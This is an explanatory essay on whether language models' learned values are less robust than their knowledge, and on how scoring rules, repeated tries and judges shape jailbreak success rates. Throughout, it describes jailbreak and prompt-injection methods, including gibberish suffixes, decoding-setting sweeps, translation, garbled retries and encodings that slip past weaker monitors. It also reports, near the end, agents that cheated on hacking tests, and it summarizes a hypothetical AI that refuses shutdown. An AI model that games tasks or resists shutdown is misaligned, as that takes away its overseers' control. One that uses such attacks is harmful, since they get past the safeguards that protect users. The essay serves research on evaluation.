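# Worst-case and average-case tests of what language models know and value

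## The claim that learned values are less robust than learned knowledge

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change or when someone changes the system itself. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be robust in two different ways. Knowledge robustness is how reliably a model keeps giving correct answers that it is able to give, and value robustness is how reliably it keeps acting on the values its developers trained it to have, for instance by declining to help with a poisoning. A common view in AI safety is that value robustness is much weaker, and people draw large conclusions from this view about how far anyone could trust more powerful systems.

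Models mostly acquire knowledge and values at different stages of training. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Predicting well requires facts, grammar, some arithmetic and a fair grasp of what people want and disapprove of, so the model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. A pretrained model will continue a request for a bomb recipe about as readily as a request for a cake recipe. In post-training, developers train the model to imitate examples of good replies, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a network trained to predict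 which replies human raters prefer. Refusals and most other behaviour that looks guided by values come mainly from post-training, though it also improves skills such as mathematics and coding. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. It may be a role-play, a long run of invented dialogues, or a string of gibberish that a program found by trial and error.

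### "Capabilities generalize further than alignment"

The claim is usually summarized by a slogan from 2022, "capabilities generalize further than alignment." Capabilities are what a system can do, including what it knows. Alignment is whether it pursues what its developers intended, and to generalize is to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, included the slogan in his list *AGI Ruin*, in a passage that Byrnes quotes at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," Yudkowsky wrote, and training then corrects the belief. But nothing corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training case and differs from it elsewhere.

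Soares made the fuller statement the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*. He imagines a team that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let designated characters remove them from the game, and answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer anything else, so the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then a system starts to work well in domains far outside its training, a jump that Soares calls the sharp left turn. It keeps its skills in these domains but is no longer willing to let the operators shut it down. Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so skills fall into a kind of attractor well. A system in that well could have many different aims, and nothing pulls them towards the developers' aims with comparable force. He cites human evolution as a precedent.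 Natural selection optimized our ancestors for leaving descendants, and it produced people whose abilities were general enough to take them to the Moon, but who also invented condoms to avoid having children.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay from the company Goodfire AI, describes the asymmetry in terms of self-correction. Suppose flawed data give a model a tendency to assume that the answers to logarithm problems begin with a 2. Eventually the model uses such an answer and its code fails or a simulated bridge behaves absurdly. A capable model traces the error and learns not to trust the assumption. Now suppose other flawed data produce a model that values both being nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well notice this about itself, but it will use its existing values to decide what to do about it, and no failure comparable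 to a program crash will show which of the two values was the mistake.

These arguments are about systems that pursue goals over long periods and meet new options as they go. Evidence from today's chatbots bears on them only indirectly, as Soares acknowledged when he wrote in advance that a language model's success with moral questions would be "not much evidence either way". He also admits that most of the warning evidence he expects is evidence people have already seen, which is inconvenient for his position.

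Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that the reverse is likely true. He starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training with human feedback, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. Millidge argues that judging is easier than doing. Reward models often work even though they are small additions to a large network, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. Adults rarely go wrong by mistaking a bad outcome for a good one; they go wrong because they don't know what they want or fail to bring it about. A cautious system can treat any outcome it is unsure of as bad, but no similar rule helps a system that is unsure how to bring about an outcome in a complicated world. He also argues that people write so much about their values that a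 model learns them during pretraining with almost no extra effort.

Much of this supports the claim that models will understand what people value. Soares's imaginary systems also understand this, and they get the moral dilemmas right. But value robustness concerns what a model does, and a model that can explain why a request is dangerous and then grants it has failed on values despite its knowledge. Millidge partly acknowledges this gap. He says he does not fully understand how training instils values in an agent, and he allows that a reward model may have adversarial modes, which are bad outputs that it scores highly and that a stronger model could find by optimizing directly against it. His case for robust values therefore covers ordinary conditions but not those in which something searches for failures.

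### What a jailbreak is evidence of

The usual empirical support for the slogan, which is simpler than any of these arguments, is that a jailbreak removes a model's values but not its competence. In a forum exchange over Millidge's thesis, one participant called the thesis untrue in practice because models do not become useless after a jailbreak. The reasoning seems to be that if alignment generalized further than capabilities, an input strange enough to break the alignment should have broken the capabilities first. Instead, the jailbroken model competently answers a question it should have declined.

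The defender of the thesis replied that learning human values could still be easier than getting things done in the world, as the thesis claimed, however many jailbreaks there were. The defender added that many jailbreaks are cases of a person misusing a model, often for something as minor as offensive text, and are weak evidence about the model's own aims. The critic answered that learning what human values are is part of learning about reality, and has little to do with whether a system tends to act on them.

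The critic looks right on that last point. The original observation, that a jailbroken model keeps its competence, is shakier. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks considerably reduce a model's accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, so the observation holds only for some attacks. Some people also draw a stronger conclusion than fragility. They take jailbreaks to show that the intended values were never there, as the title of the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* suggests.

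Even if a jailbroken model's competence does survive intact, this is partly because of how people search for jailbreaks. Attackers want usable answers, so they discard inputs that make the model incoherent, and they keep and share the ones that break the refusal but leave everything else intact. They aren't looking for factual errors. If someone instead searched for inputs that made the model insist that 31 + 26 is 42, the model might well still refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. An observer could then claim, with equally good evidence, that knowledge is less robust than values.

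### The measurement objection

Set out in steps, the objection to the usual evidence is this:

1. Researchers mostly judge a model's values by failures that someone searched for.
2. They mostly judge its knowledge by typical questions, which the model answers once.
3. On the same material, a successful search for failures never scores a model better than typical questions do, and it usually scores it worse.
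4. So a gap between the two scores can appear even where the model's knowledge and its values are equally robust.

Premises 1 and 2 are generalizations about practice, and they have exceptions. Premise 3 follows from how the scores are built. Two formulas make this plain, and both appear in the work of Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI paper that uses them to contrast two ways of training a model. They serve equally well for scoring one:

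$$\text{average-case loss} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial loss} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\Big[\max_{t\in T} L(f(t(x)),y)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input, $f(x)$ is the model's reply and $y$ is the right answer. The tester draws inputs and their right answers from the distribution $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The loss $L$ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The attacker can make any change $t$ in the set $T$, which turns the input into $t(x)$ without changing the right answer. The "max" selects the change in $T$ that gives the highest loss.

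The same paper gives a factual example. The input $x$ is a sum such as 31 + 26, $y$ is 57, and $D$ covers sums of two-digit numbers. The researchers told the model to disregard any text inside a pair of "ignore" tags and let the attacker insert any text there except a closing tag. $T$ is the set of all such insertions, none of which changes the correct answer. If $f(t(x))$ is 42, which was one of the attacker's goals in the experiments, $L$ is 1.

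For values, let $x$ be a request for help in plagiarizing an essay. $D$ is a collection of requests that break the developer's policy, and $y$ is any reply that the policy allows, in practice a refusal or something close to it. $T$ contains every rewording, including any that add role-play or false credentials, after which helping would still break the policy. $L$ is 1 if $f(t(x))$ gives the forbidden help.

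The same symbols apply here, but two of them are much harder to define. Someone has to judge whether a reply counts as forbidden help, and Zaremba and colleagues note that even human evaluators often disagree. Plagiarism is one of their examples, since a reply may offer general information or enough detail to act on. The boundary of $T$ is also unclear. A question about how universities detect plagiarism is close to the original request, yet answering it may be fine. If so, an attacker who gets that answer has changed $y$ without making the model fail. The arithmetic task has neither problem, because it is unambiguous and a simple check settles whether the model failed. This difference alone could account for some of any measured gap between values and knowledge.

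To return to premise 3, the adversarial loss cannot be lower than the average-case loss, because leaving the input alone counts as one of the changes in $T$, so for every $x$ the maximum is at least as large as the loss on $x$ itself. It can be much higher. Suppose a model fails on exactly one of 100 permitted wordings of every question, factual or moral. A tester who picks wordings at random records a failure 1% of the time, while an attacker who always finds the bad wording records a failure every time. If the tester checks the model's facts and the attacker checks its values, the model appears to know things firmly and to value almost nothing, although it handles both kinds of question the same way.

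Real attackers find the worst input they can with limited tries, computing power and access, rather than computing the maximum. A published attack result is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial loss, and it depends on those limits and on how the tester counts repeated tries. The second formula also averages over $x$, while a stricter worst-case standard would look for the worst $x$ too.

With two subjects and two kinds of input there are four measurements to make:

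| | Typical inputs | Inputs that an attacker searched for |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Ordinary factual questions and sums | The same questions, with changes that should not affect the answer |
| **Values** | Ordinary use, and harmful requests in plain words | Jailbreaks |

The popular comparison tests knowledge on typical inputs and values under attack, so it changes both the subject and the kind of input. A matched test changes only the subject and keeps the attacker, the budget and the scoring rule the same. It must also start with inputs on which the model passes without an attack, because failing a plain question or granting an undisguised harmful request shows that the model never learned the fact or the value, not that what it learned is fragile. For values, the tester also has to choose what counts as "typical". Most people never ask a chatbot for anything harmful, so a test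 made of plain harmful requests is already some way from ordinary use.

### "Less robust" and "not robust enough"

If the objection holds, jailbreaks are not evidence that learned values are less robust than learned knowledge. It does not show that the two are equally robust, and it does not affect the arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares, which never relied on jailbreaks. It also applies to only one of two claims that people often conflate.

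The claim that a model's values are less robust than its knowledge differs from the claim that they are not robust enough, and either can be true without the other. How robust the values need to be depends on what the model is for and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose that under some attacker a model gives false answers to one in ten questions about facts it knows, and dangerous help on one in 10,000 harmful requests. Its values are far more robust than its knowledge, but a million harmful requests will still yield dangerous help about 100 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the help concerns essays or pathogens. Conversely, a model whose values are much less robust than its knowledge may be good enough for a job in which the worst possible failure is a rude reply.

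Showing that learned values are less robust than learned knowledge requires a matched test of both. Whether values are robust enough is a separate question, and a single attack result can show that they are not, given a realistic attacker and a stated tolerance, even if nobody attacked the model's arithmetic. Much of the dispute over the slogan is about this second question. According to Byrnes, optimists say that an AI with a robust motivation to be obedient or harmless can let that motivation guide it through a wide range of situations. Pessimists ask whether the motivation is robust in the first place, once the AI keeps generating new ideas and options for itself. Byrnes leans towards the pessimists because of how much upheaval a motivation would have to withstand.

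A failure of values is dangerous when the model keeps the skills needed to do damage. A model whose skills failed whenever its values did would be mostly harmless. Comparing the overall robustness of values and knowledge doesn't settle whether a dangerous failure can occur, because values can fail on some input while the relevant skills remain, even in a model whose knowledge is more fragile overall. The critic's observation in the forum exchange is good evidence for this narrower point, since one jailbreak that produces a competent and harmful answer shows that such inputs exist for that model.

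## How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Researchers usually report the results of attacks on a model's values as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is the share of goals the attacker reached, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. A goal is a request such as "help me create a phishing website", and the attacker may have had one try at it or several hundred.

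Two testers with the same model and the same goals can therefore publish very different rates without either making a mistake. The rates depend on which inputs they try, how many tries each goal gets, how they combine the tries, and who decides whether a reply counts as a failure. People who test knowledge tend to make these choices differently.

### Which inputs the tester tries

Chu and colleagues ran a large comparison of jailbreaks on 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. They reported that even without a jailbreak, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, complied with 31% of the requests, and Vicuna 7B, another small model, complied with 52%. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

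The models look less unsafe once one reads the requests, as Chouldechova and colleagues did. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps and another is for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers, and no reasonable reading of the policies forbids answering either. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy line by line. Complying would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the ten begin with "Can you", so they are questions about whether the model is able to do something forbidden rather than requests to do it. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation in the sample replies that Chu and colleagues published. Yet Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80% in this category as a sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were ignoring an explicit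 prohibition.

A factual quiz can have bad questions too. Even with better questions, nobody knows how to match the difficulty of two different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this problem for comparisons between kinds of harm, where the test on adult content may in effect be at beginner level and the one on hate speech at graduate level. The problem seems worse when comparing tests of facts with tests of values. If a model gets 95% on a quiz and refuses 90% of harmful requests, comparing the two numbers means little, because whoever wrote the quiz could have moved the first one almost anywhere by picking other questions. Chouldechova and colleagues do allow one kind of comparison, in which both sets of requests come from real use in the proportions in which people send them. The two rates then describe how often each kind of failure happens in practice, whatever the difficulty.

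### How many tries each goal gets

Chatbots normally choose each next word partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Let $p$ be the chance that the model fails on a single try. It passes with chance $1-p$. If $p$ stays the same and the tries are independent, it passes $N$ times in a row with chance $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } N \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

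For the same model with $p = 0.01$, this is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392.

The number 392 comes from Huang and colleagues, who proposed an attack called generation exploitation. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. They drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The attack scored 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat. In their comparison, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of gibberish to append to the request, scored only 0.31. But GCG got a single reply per request, generated after the last of its 500 search steps.

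Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing the two-year survival rate under one treatment with the three-year rate under another. They suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 chances, using the strings it had passed through during its search. How GCG would have done on that test is unknown. Generation exploitation may still be the more effective attack, but the two scores aren't evidence that it is.

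Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered, 50 times each, and counted a request as a success if any of the 50 replies was one. The score was 0.83, compared with the one-shot baseline of 0.31 that Chu and colleagues had reported. Repetition came close to the best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison, which had scored 0.88 on this model with about 50 tries per request, and it beat most of the others, which had scored below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature, the main control on randomness, to 2.0, which is far higher than usual and likely to make a model produce a lot of nonsense.

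Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None worked with one try each, but half worked at least once when each was tried 100 times, according to the judge that gave the lowest figure. A single value of $p$ can produce both results. A model with a 0.7% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, would fail at least once in 100 tries on about half of the requests, and would get through 50 single tries without failing about 70% of the time.

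The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that keeps rewording the request was allowed up to 25 replies per request and scored 64% on Vicuna, while one that wraps the request in nested science-fiction stories was allowed only one and scored 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the storytelling attack rose to 66%. The rewording attack also lost four of its five starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a single reply overstates robustness and can also change which model appears safer.

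The formula describes repeated tries at the same request, not attacks in general. If $p$ is zero for a request, repeating it will never succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises $p$ from one try to the next and succeeds more often than the formula predicts.

### How the tester combines the tries

The one-shot rate is an average over single tries. The any-of-$N$ rate counts a goal as met if at least one of $N$ tries succeeds. The gap between the two rates depends on how a model's failures are distributed, which cannot be determined from the one-shot rate.

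Two hypothetical models each receive the same 1,000 harmful requests. The first has a 1% chance of giving forbidden help on each request. The second always gives forbidden help on ten of the requests and never on the other 990.

| | Expected failures on a single try | Requests with at least one failure in 392 tries | Requests with a failure on every one of 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1% chance of failure on every request** | 1% | 98% | practically 0% |
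| **Certain failure on 1% of requests, none on the rest** | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Both models score 99% on a one-shot test. Under the any-of-392 rule, the first appears to have almost no values, while the second still scores 99%.

The calculation in the table works the same way for factual questions as for harmful requests. If the first model had a 1% chance of a wrong answer on each of 1,000 factual questions, it would score 99% on an ordinary quiz, and most people would say that it knows the material. If each question were asked 392 times and counted as failed if any answer was wrong, the model's score would fall to 2%. If one tester gave this model the ordinary quiz and another gave it the harmful requests under the any-of-392 rule, they would report 99% for knowledge and 2% for values. The entire gap would come from the scoring rule, since the model fails at the same rate per attempt on both.

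Real models lie somewhere between the two rows, and changing their settings can move them. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the generation exploitation experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. The chance of success fell on many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero on many others. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but even small chances of success add up over 49 tries. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable, but on this evidence most of those settings only spread its failures over more requests.

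When an attack has many prompts to choose from, its success rate also depends on whether the attacker may use a different prompt for each request. Suppose each of ten jailbreaks works on a different tenth of the requests. If an attack on a request counts as a success when any of the ten works, the success rate is 100%. If the tester scores each jailbreak over all the requests and reports the best one, it is 10%. Published papers have used "Top-1" for both measures.

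### Who judges

The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Nguyen and colleagues show that the choice can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. One attack they tried translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, then translates the reply back into English. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% when the judge looked only for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model instructed to rate how specific and convincing each reply was. Nguyen and colleagues read the replies chosen for one of the models and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

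The success rate in the repeated-request experiment also depended on the scoring rule. With 100 replies to each of the 50 requests, the rate was 100% when scored by the phrase list, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by the language model. One person who read the replies informally put it at about 42%. Some replies counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

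Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes on a one-shot rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of failure. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. On average the tester will then measure

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

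In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge catches 76% of the first system's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies, while for the second system the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured failure rates are therefore 0.46 and 0.60, and a reader would conclude that the first system is clearly safer. Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is not enough, but researchers rarely report its accuracy separately for each system. They have good reason to report it, since one team found that its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. The same team's attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time under a rule-based judge. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the order reversed,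 with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False positives also build up over repeated tries. A judge might wrongly flag a random 1% of the replies from a model that never gives forbidden help. Over 392 tries per request, that judge would flag at least one reply to 98% of the requests, and the model would appear to have failed on those requests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, suggests that something like this affects published results. People labelled more than 6,000 replies that four models had given to harmful requests, most of them under attack. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly garbled copies of a request and needs only one success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack according to an automated judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that people also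 considered harmful. The audit also reports that four widely used judges did little better than chance on the labelled replies. This result doesn't show how well the judges do on all replies, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless replies also contradict its percentages, so the size of the correction to the attacks' success rates is uncertain.

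Judges disagree partly because they define failure differently. The labellers in that audit counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. The second judge in the translation experiment required a specific and convincing answer. The labellers' standard seems better for testing value robustness, since a model that earnestly explains how to make a weapon has abandoned the value even if it gets the chemistry wrong. Judging how dangerous the reply is would require checking the chemistry.

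Facts are much easier to mark. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, each written to have a single, indisputable answer. The true positive rate is then close to 1 and the false positive rate close to 0, so the measured rate is close to the true one.

If an answer key is wrong on one question in 100, a model loses the point for that question whether the tester asks it once or 392 times. But when a judge misgrades 1% of replies at random, the chance of at least one error grows with every try. Moving from one try to many can therefore make a model's values look much worse because of judging errors, while errors in the key hardly affect its score on facts. This holds only for factual questions with short answers. An essay on the causes of a war also needs a judge, so its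 grading is subject to the same random errors.

### Scores for capabilities depend on the rule too

Rules for combining tries matter just as much for skills, and there the most common many-try rule favours the model. When a model writes code, automatic tests can pick out a working program from a pile of broken ones, so one success is often enough. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. A customer-service agent that issues the right refund on one try in five is no use to anyone, and for such work *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ tries succeed. If a model attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

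$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ tries out of $n$. The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of picks that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. With two successes in four tries and $k = 2$, there are six possible pairs. One pair contains only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@2 is 83% and pass^2 is 17%, while the plain success rate is 50%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that both estimates assume earlier tries leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

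The scoring rule makes a large difference for current models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 did about equally well on a single try, succeeding 58.3% and 57.4% of the time. But Astra succeeded on all 20 tries for 46.9% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 for only 17.6%. If one success in 20 tries were enough, Kimi-K3 would score 93.9%.

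Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in much the same way as the two imaginary models in the table. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) states that, for a single task, pass^k is the one-try success rate raised to the power $k$ if the runs are independent. If Astra had a 58.3% chance on every task, it would succeed on all 20 tries about 0.002% of the time. It did so on nearly half the tasks, so most of its failures must be on the same tasks. Kimi-K3's failures are more spread out. An older result has the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks with one try and on 25% in all eight tries. If the runs were independent and it had a 61% chance on every task, the second figure would be about 2%.

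The any-of-$N$ attack success rate is 1 minus pass^N for acceptable behaviour, because an attacker fails to reach a goal only if the model behaves acceptably on all $N$ tries. Generation exploitation's rate of 0.89 thus corresponds roughly to a pass^392 of 11% for refusing. Comparing a pass@k coding score with an any-of-$N$ jailbreak score applies the most generous rule to skills, since one success is enough to pass, and the strictest to values, since one failure is enough to fail.

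Even when each task gets a plain success rate, the tester still has to decide how much success is enough. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It also uses an 80% horizon, which is shorter because models succeed less often on longer tasks. Suppose a model completes 50% of the tasks that need an hour and 80% of those that need 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, although both describe the same abilities. A stricter requirement, such as 99%, would give an even shorter horizon.

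### Questions chosen because models fail them

Some factual tests are adversarial in a sense, which might seem to answer the complaint that only tests of values are adversarial. Wei and colleagues collected SimpleQA's questions "adversarially" against GPT-4's responses, meaning they looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rejected submissions that leading models could already answer. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes ADVQA, for which people competed to write questions that models would get wrong. Of their 399 questions, 182 were kept after editing. One asks who is president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. The right answer was Vladimir Putin, but GPT-4 answered "Russia".

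Low scores on these sets are still not comparable to jailbreak results. In the two loss formulas, filtering changes the distribution $D$, while an attacker looks for a change $t$ to a given question. When a model misses a SimpleQA question, it most likely never knew the answer. The BRICS question is closer to an attack, because GPT-4 presumably knew which country the R stands for and who its president was, and the wording made it stop halfway. But its author wrote a new question instead of altering one that the model had answered correctly.

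Filtering also finds only some kinds of failure. If the two models in the table each answer 1,000 factual questions once, each will miss about ten. On a second try, the model whose errors are spread out will correctly answer 99% of the questions it missed, while the model whose errors are concentrated will miss all of its own again. A filter that keeps the questions a model misses on a single try is therefore much better at finding gaps in knowledge than at finding unreliable answers. The results also depend on which model did the filtering. Questions that GPT-4 missed are just hard questions to a later model, whereas an attacker works on the model under test and learns from its replies.

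## How values hold up in ordinary use and under attack

Most of what researchers know about how well models' values hold up comes from attacks. They have much less evidence about how often a model abandons its values when nobody is trying to make it do so, and most of the cases reported in 2026 happened in unusual tests.

### What attackers have achieved

Automated attacks on chatbots became popular in 2023 with GCG, which adds a gibberish suffix to a prompt. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers use a network's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output, to find alterations that make the network misclassify a picture. Text is harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to produce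 a suffix of 20 word pieces, for a total of 256,000 queries. Skilled people working by trial and error still routinely outperform programs of this kind.

Testing a defence only against weak attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues complain that people who propose a defence usually test it against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or against a generic attack given little computing power. They took 12 recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and chose an attack to suit each one. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes inputs, scores them by how the model responds, and uses the best to propose better ones. In one version, a language model writes the inputs, and reinforcement learning trains it to write more successful ones. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences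 by hand.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences are meant to keep a model focused on its user's instructions. A standard set of fixed attacks had got past them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. A third defence adds an optimized safety prompt, and two different attacks beat it on 98% and 96% of a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so misjudged replies are an unlikely explanation. They wanted to know whether each defence works at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not measure how much an attack would need.

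Some of these results have little to do with values. Many of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. One successful injection presented the malicious steps as necessary for finishing the user's task. A model that follows them has misjudged what its user needs. In the test of another defence, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of the correct answer. The results on harmful requests, such as the 98%, are much more direct evidence about value robustness.

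Expert time is more useful to a defender than a success rate, because it shows how much effort an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, times how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to jailbreak, because a publicly known weakness had not been fixed. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the jailbreaks experts settle on need not make a model less competent, as some others do.

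Attackers kept succeeding in 2026. AISI's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February, introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of GPT-5.6 testing up to its launch. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had far more access than ordinary users.

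How long an attack takes depends heavily on what the company chose to defend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports times from about 30 minutes to about five hours for different providers' latest models. The time falls to about ten minutes for requests that companies have worked less hard to block. General ability seems to matter little. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). This counts against the view that values become robust simply because models understand more.

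Most individual attacks fail, even where repeated attempts always succeed eventually. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising given that each faced tens of thousands of attempts.

### The model and the filters around it

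A commercial chatbot consists of a model and the filters around it, which are usually other models that read the conversation and can block it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage filter. First, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic by reading Claude's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The probe passes any exchange that looks suspicious to a more powerful classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Anthropic reported the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak against the system. The company also acknowledged that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

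A good filter protects people regardless of the model's values. If the filter blocks a weapon recipe, the user never sees the recipe, but the model has still written it. An attack can also exploit a weakness in the filter alone. AISI gives the example of an attacker who uses a language or encoding that a capable model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

The seven-hour figure therefore measures how well the whole product resists attack, including the model's filters and other safeguards. AISI credits recent progress to better safety training, monitoring and faster repairs, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. To measure how robust the model's values are, the same experts would have to attack the same model with its filters off. Attacks on models that anyone can download come close to this test, since users can disable the filters, and AISI finds these models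 quick to break. But an attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which is a different kind of attack.

Filters also make it harder to compare how well a model's values and knowledge hold up under attack. A comparable test of knowledge would measure how many hours the same experts need to find a prompt that makes the same model give wrong answers to a wide range of questions it can normally answer. A filter that guards only against harmful requests improves the score for values without affecting the score for knowledge.

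### Failures without an attacker

Some of the clearest figures from 2026 come from tests of hacking skill, in which an agent (a model that works through a task over many steps and can use tools) has to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's counts of runs in which an agent took a shortcut around the intended task or broke the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The true rates may be higher, since an automated monitor looked for these cases and could have missed some.

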